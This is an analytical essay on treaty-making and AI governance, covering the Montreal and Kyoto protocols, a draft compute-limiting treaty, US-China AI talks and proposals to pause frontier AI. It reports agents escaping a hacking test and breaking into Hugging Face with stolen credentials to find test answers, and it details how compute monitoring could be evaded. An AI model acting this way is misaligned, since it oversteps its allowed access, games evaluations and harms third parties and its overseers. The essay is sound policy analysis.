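The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In the model, suppose an outsider loses 0.05 in trade for every member of the treaty. Staying out still saves it 1.5, but once the treaty has more than 30 members, the trade loss is larger and every remaining outsider joins. The trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the hard part is getting past 30 members. The model ignores members' own losses from limiting trade, which must be small enough that they would carry out the threat.

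The Montreal Protocol's negotiators set a threshold for participation, so the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances had ratified it. By January 1989 it had 46 members or signatories, and the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that the early members included all the major producers.

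China and India planned to build millions of refrigerators and saw no reason to pay more to help fix a problem that rich countries had caused. The Protocol already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and every country belongs today.

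Cheating was also easy to detect without inspecting anyone's factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Air samples can reveal CFC production without revealing anything about military bases, a kind of monitoring that Coe and Vaynman found to be rare in arms control.

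### Why Kyoto did worse

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12. In July 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, as the Protocol did. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and the Protocol took effect only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

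Kyoto had an enforcement rule but no penalty for leaving. A country that missed its target had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, which cancelled the obligation. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying credits abroad and several because their industries had collapsed with communism. Countries without targets, led by China, greatly increased their emissions. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that Kyoto also did worse than trade and finance treaties in Hoffman and Poirier's review.

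A second round of targets, agreed in 2012 to cover 2013 to 2020, did not take effect until 31 December 2020.

Copying Montreal's trade limits would not have saved Kyoto. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and a customs officer could identify a refrigerator that contained them. But almost all traded goods take fossil fuel to make, so a ban on goods from non-members would have hurt the members too, and outsiders would not have believed the threat. Montreal is therefore a good reference class for agreements that cover a product with few makers, have cheap first steps and can credibly shut outsiders out, but a misleading one for other agreements.

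### Treaty-making in 2025 and 2026

Three large negotiations have been running in the past two years, and all three have missed their original dates.

| Negotiation | Original target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adoption in May 2024 | Adopted in May 2025; missing annex now due in May 2027 |
| Plastics treaty | Text by the end of 2024 | No agreed text; talks resume in March 2027 |
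| Shipping emissions rules | Adoption in October 2025, in force in 2027 | No vote; talks on a new text in April 2027, in force in 2029 at the earliest |

The pandemic treaty tests how governments react to a shock. Covid-19 had killed millions by the time governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate, and the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines in return for samples. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. That month one of the agreement's original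 negotiators warned of lost momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November governments repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

A forecaster would have been right to expect the pandemic to produce a treaty text but wrong to expect binding rules within five years. The deadlock is over who pays and who benefits, the kind of dispute that the Montreal Protocol settled with a fund.

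Work on the plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timetable. Talks collapsed in August 2025 after opposition from oil-producing countries, and *Plastic pollution* (Premium Beauty News, 2026) describes the document that followed a year later as less ambitious. In October the chair thought a deal was possible in March (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). A campaign group responded angrily to his revised text of December because it excludes hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastic, from the treaty's scope (Ocean Conservancy, *A Gut Punch*). As of 5 December, countries remained divided over limits on production (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). Countries are more likely to agree on a weaker text, but it is less likely to reduce plastic, which is how Hoffman and Poirier explain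 the poor results of large negotiations.

The shipping talks came closest to success. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, approved draft rules by 63 votes to 16. They combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships that emit too much. Port officials can check foreign ships, so the rules would have been fairly easy to enforce. Then the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, and in October governments voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year. Members of the Montreal Protocol had used trade restrictions to punish countries that stayed out, but here an opponent used similar pressure against countries that wanted to join.

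A year later, countries still did not vote on the global fee for shipping emissions. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) finds that most countries supported the core design but a handful blocked it. The meeting ended on 4 December with the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) judges weaker than the 2025 deal. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) quotes IMO head Arsenio Dominguez saying that the talks had brought the rules a step closer. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how drastically international politics would change, and defended the lack of a vote by saying that a divided membership would struggle to carry out the rules (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions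 talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

Two researchers writing in Nature call the wider pattern "institutional paralysis", according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. The description fits these three talks better than treaties as a whole, because troubled talks get most of the attention. A World Trade Organization agreement against harmful fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025, and a treaty to protect life in the high seas followed in January 2026.

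The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, had 172 members by January 2026. American participation survived changes of the party in power in both directions. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* reports that Donald Trump signed the domestic law behind it in 2020 and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022, but also lists threats to the arrangement. The high seas treaty took almost two decades from the first UN working group to the final text, so a forecast that it would not be finished in a given year would nearly always have been correct.

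## A treaty limiting the computing power used for AI

Governments have negotiated over plastic and shipping emissions, but not yet over compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A full draft treaty does exist, however. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that governments stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people go on using existing models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI far smarter than people could kill everyone.

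The draft is a proposal, and it states that the political will for it does not exist. But it assumes a lot about how governments would behave once the United States and China wanted a treaty, and those assumptions may be too optimistic.

### Who must join

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries might join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

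Nearly every country would have to obey the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too high. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public closed models.

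Scher and colleagues expect other countries to follow the two powers, if necessary under the threat of sanctions. Those countries would also have a reason to join because only members could buy AI chips. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked in a similar way, and in both cases the threat of losing access is credible because a few companies make nearly all of the product. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, is an awkward case because few governments recognise it as a state. It already admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

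It is harder to see why the United States and China would agree in the first place. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. In Grace's model of two rivals, a disaster has a payoff of −10, the same as losing the race, and at a 10% risk each side wants to build regardless of what the other does. If the payoff of a disaster is −D instead, building alone at a 10% risk is worth 8 − 0.1D, which is negative once D exceeds 80. The race then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. This only requires leaders to think extinction more than eight times as bad as losing to their rival, a modest requirement. But they would also have to believe that the risk is 10%, and that the other government believes it too. In 1946 both superpowers knew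 what an atomic bomb could do, and the Baruch Plan still failed.

### The limits on training

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty cannot take those models back, but it might stop people from improving them much.

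The main ceiling is below the computing power needed to train good models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues note that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the 1922 naval treaty made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

To get permission, a developer would have to show its code and training data to the technical body and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A company training a mid-sized model in France would therefore need consent from both Washington and Beijing, unless it qualified for one of the draft's exemptions, which cover uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before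 training, so the draft uses FLOP, an imperfect substitute that inspectors can count.

The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. It lets groups of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, go unmonitored. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format used for training. Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of this in practice, so 16 chips do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second, or 1.37 × 10²¹ per day. At that rate, the chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, assuming that they are equally efficient, and includes Scher and colleagues' views on detecting them.

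| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

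Scher and colleagues conclude that 16 chips could not practically reach the main ceiling. But the ceiling for improving existing models is ten times lower, and 16 chips would pass it in under eleven weeks. A hundred hidden chips would pass the main ceiling in about four months. A data centre with 100,000 chips could break the treaty in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch it all the time.

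### Finding and watching the chips

Every cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Monitoring the production of new chips is the easier part. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. China's own chip industry complicates this, but Scher and colleagues still consider monitoring production quite feasible.

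Existing chips are harder to track. Intelligence agencies can spot the largest data centres by their size and electricity use. To find smaller ones, each government would have to search sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and sometimes send in the police, while foreign officials observe. Some other plans would ignore old chips on the grounds that new ones will soon vastly outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because each rival would assume that the other was hiding some chips. These are good reasons to search, but small clusters would still be hard to find, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could sabotage the search on its own territory.

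A violator could also spread a training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and bans research on training methods suited to scattered chips. Researchers had published such methods before the draft appeared, so a ban could only slow further improvement.

Once the chips are in declared places, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). They could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would largely confine chips to inference. In future, chips might be able to report securely on their own use, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this would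 take two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to be on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

The proposal would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, since inspections can expose secrets, but concedes that other members might find this unfair. This is also a concern for forecasters, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so at those sites.

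Scher and colleagues considered stricter and looser designs. The strictest would end the production of AI chips and destroy existing ones, so a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected it because it would also end useful AI services. A more gradual version would register data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Inspectors could keep up more easily, but anyone cheating would have more time to hide chips.

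### The limits on research

A ceiling on FLOP becomes less effective each year because the same number of FLOP yields more capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To give constant protection, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than 1 after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

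By this reasoning, the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, set with the models of August 2025 in mind, is already out of date. At a threefold gain each year, an equally strict ceiling would now be about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty must therefore ban the research too, although they call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea. Their ban would cover better training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish work the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

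Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research ban because few people have the critical skills. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to catch. The Soviet Union concealed a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands, so a state should have little trouble concealing a few dozen programmers. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify and requires the most trust, and without it the other limits would become ineffective within a few years.

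In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI development much, so inspectors could let people keep running them. Since then AI has taken over most of the coding and a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If existing models can invent better training methods, inspectors would have to check what people use them for. Scher and colleagues had warned that this kind of monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible.

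### Inspections and the response to violations

Any member could request a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a site it suspected. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours and would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Although this makes inspections harder to block, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

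The draft compensates by relying on each power's own intelligence services. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. SALT also relied on each side's own means of checking, but the satellites that can count missile silos cannot see what a chip is calculating.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let members take "drastic actions" in self-defence, including pre-emptive ones, to stop somebody from building superintelligence. Such threats could work against a small country. But the United States and China could presumably veto the council's measures, and the main deterrent for each would be the threat that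 the other would resume the race or attack. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and share information. The diplomacy of 2026 is roughly at that first stage. Earlier, American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

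Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. In July, Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that former officials supported the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Little is public about the talks held that month, but Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials used them to defend training models on the output of stronger ones.

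In September, China and the US discussed AI in their trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under that process, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss protocols for AI agents that escape control and for attacks by non-state groups. He had in mind a recent case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he held OpenAI's management responsible.

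Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. Both promised another exchange by or in November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

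Bessent promised that a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Nobody seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue by 5 December, so either the leaders' meeting served as the November exchange, officials met quietly, or they missed the date.

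The meeting's main result on AI was a shared principle. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, a difference that a written text would have to settle. The principle goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way to check that either army follows it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's brief summary, also mentions "minimum guardrails" for AI safety without explaining them.

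| Part of the draft treaty | What it would require | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Dialogue between the two |
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | No limit |
| Chips | Shared register, foreign inspectors | American licences that keep the best chips from China |
| Research | Ban on work that makes AI more capable | Plan to exchange testing methods |
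| Inspections | Access within 24 hours | None |
| Violations | Explanation within five days, then sanctions or force | Incident channel, with no published rules |

None of the steps so far requires either country to give up anything it wants. Telling a rival about a runaway AI agent is close to a matching problem, since both countries gain if the warning arrives and neither gains much from silence beyond avoiding embarrassment. Agreement on the channel for these warnings is therefore only weak evidence that the two would agree to limit training.

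### Chip controls and the dispute over distillation

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rented chips entirely.

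The rule and the draft treaty both depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them, and Scher and colleagues cite American export controls as a precedent. But the treaty would give China chips for joining, while the rule withholds them regardless of what China does about safety. The rule may also make a later treaty harder to verify. Bessent said China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it is trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors could no longer rely on a handful of companies in friendly countries to count the world's chips.

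The other dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters quotes an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

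Distillation would also complicate a compute treaty, because a developer that copies what a large model has learned needs fewer FLOP than one that trains from scratch. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be less strict for anyone who could query a better model. The draft's list of approved methods could exclude distillation for runs above 10²² FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate, though a treaty would have to regulate it.

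### Sceptical and hopeful readings of the summits

Sceptics can point first to Trump, who told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might lose his country its lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain the whole US-China relationship. A quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks, which are tied to trade negotiations.

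Xi sounded more willing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The Chinese government had already called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China is weaker in chips, however, so it has more to gain from talks that might loosen American controls, and governments have often praised cooperation they expected the other side to refuse.

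The speed of events suggests a more hopeful reading. The September agreement came only four months after the leaders had agreed to talk, and it followed the Hugging Face hack and weeks of public calls for regulation. This fits the view that societies react faster to visible danger than forecasters expect, although the May summit came before the hack and the agreement might have followed anyway. Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that starting with something easy can build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but the staged plan for the treaty depends on the same idea.

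The Cold War gives that idea some support but suggests that progress would be slow. The superpowers agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. They did not specify which nuclear accidents they had to report to each other until September 1971, and they first limited their main nuclear forces in 1972. At that pace, the incident channel of 2026 would lead to limits on training in 2035, and by then the draft's thresholds would be obsolete unless somebody had stopped the research. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A published list of the incidents that each side must report would support the hopeful reading more than another declaration of principle would.

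## A pause in frontier AI development

A treaty on compute needs governments, but a pause could begin with the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The pause could be a complete halt or an agreed slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of four of these companies said publicly that development should slow. By early December they had announced no common limit on their pace and were still releasing new models.

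### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing one if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

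No lab paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026), as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its *Statement* (2026) on a later warning. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

OpenAI came closest to complying with the letter, though coincidentally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it lacked technical nuance, but said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A forecast that OpenAI would train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 that summer might well have come true without any coordination.

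### Anthropic's call and OpenAI's escaped agents

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way for labs to pause together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gives its reasons in *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic thinks AI could eventually design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Rare faults in today's models might then become more frequent with each generation until people lost control.

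Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A sincere player in a stag hunt would say the same, because each player in that game does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. The statement is a company's conditional forecast of its own conduct, so nobody can score it until both conditions hold. Until then, Anthropic has committed itself only to research on verification and to talks with other labs and governments.

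In Anthropic's view, a pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. They would need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers cheating harder to detect than in other arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it says a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. It cites the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can build such checks, but adds that doing so took decades.

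On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. It had been running its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. Axios names Modal Labs as a second victim. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

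Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the level of danger at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls, but at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and it has a reason to leave the question open because confirming it would commit the company to stopping development.

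### The July statement

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by one count, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option to pause.

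The signatories also disagreed about the option to pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing the tools before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The signatories committed themselves to very little, so the number who signed is weak evidence of how many would support an actual halt.

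### Nine hours in September

The heads of the labs went further on 12 September. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, Altman agreed at half past twelve, and at seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Musk's reply surprised people because he had stayed out of the year's earlier appeals.

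The table ranks the parts of Amodei's plan described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) from easiest to hardest and gives the status of each in early December.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with offices, badges and laptops inside each lab | Each lab separately | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The leading labs, with government help | None announced |
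| Ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | The United States, China and others | None |
| Testing of models before release, perhaps by a global body | The same governments | American hopes of exchanging testing methods with China |
| A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | The same governments | None |

Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. That is nearly impossible to check, because inspectors can see whether a lab has stopped training but not how fast it would have gone without the pledge. A forecaster who gave a high probability to "leading labs agree to slow down" could claim on 12 September to have been right, and one who gave a low probability could claim the same in December.

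The four also made up only part of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although his chief scientist had signed the July statement.

Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes him blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. On 14 September he wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His main reason was China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says he sees AI as a geopolitical contest and wants as little regulation as possible, while his allies call the warnings overblown or self-serving. Garekar thought major safety laws were unlikely before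 a major incident, and the July hack was apparently not serious enough to prompt them.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that suit the companies they are meant to restrain) or an election stunt.

### What the labs did next

OpenAI stopped training again, but for its own reasons. On 25 September it disclosed that agents searching federal government websites over the summer had acted in unexpected ways, and within hours it halted training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The previous weekend, agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents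 escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face hack were not enough. On 23 October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and the resumption of training, which suggests a halt of about four weeks.

OpenAI's halt is the closest thing to a pause so far in 2026. But OpenAI was repairing its own security, and its rivals did not announce that they would stop too. The halt shows that a leading lab can survive a few weeks without training its best models, but it is little evidence of whether labs would accept a longer stop for the public's benefit.

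The US government caused other delays. Nolan recounts that over the summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. One government could impose these delays without any agreement among the labs.

The part of Amodei's plan that needed no one else's consent moved fastest. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that it could not veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Evaluators inside several labs could one day confirm that all of them had stopped frontier development, so such access is useful groundwork for a pause as well as a safety measure.

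Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, in October, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Amodei's essay had not promised a halt to releases, but anyone who expected the events of 12 September to produce a visible gap between releases within three months was too optimistic.

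### Money and China

The labs are competing for customers, staff and investors, and a lab that slows alone may lose all three. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing share sales that could break records. The day before the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay probably cost OpenAI something, although it might have struggled to sell shares anyway after its agents had just hacked two other companies. The pressure extends beyond the labs, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and many people with no say in a pause would lose money from one.

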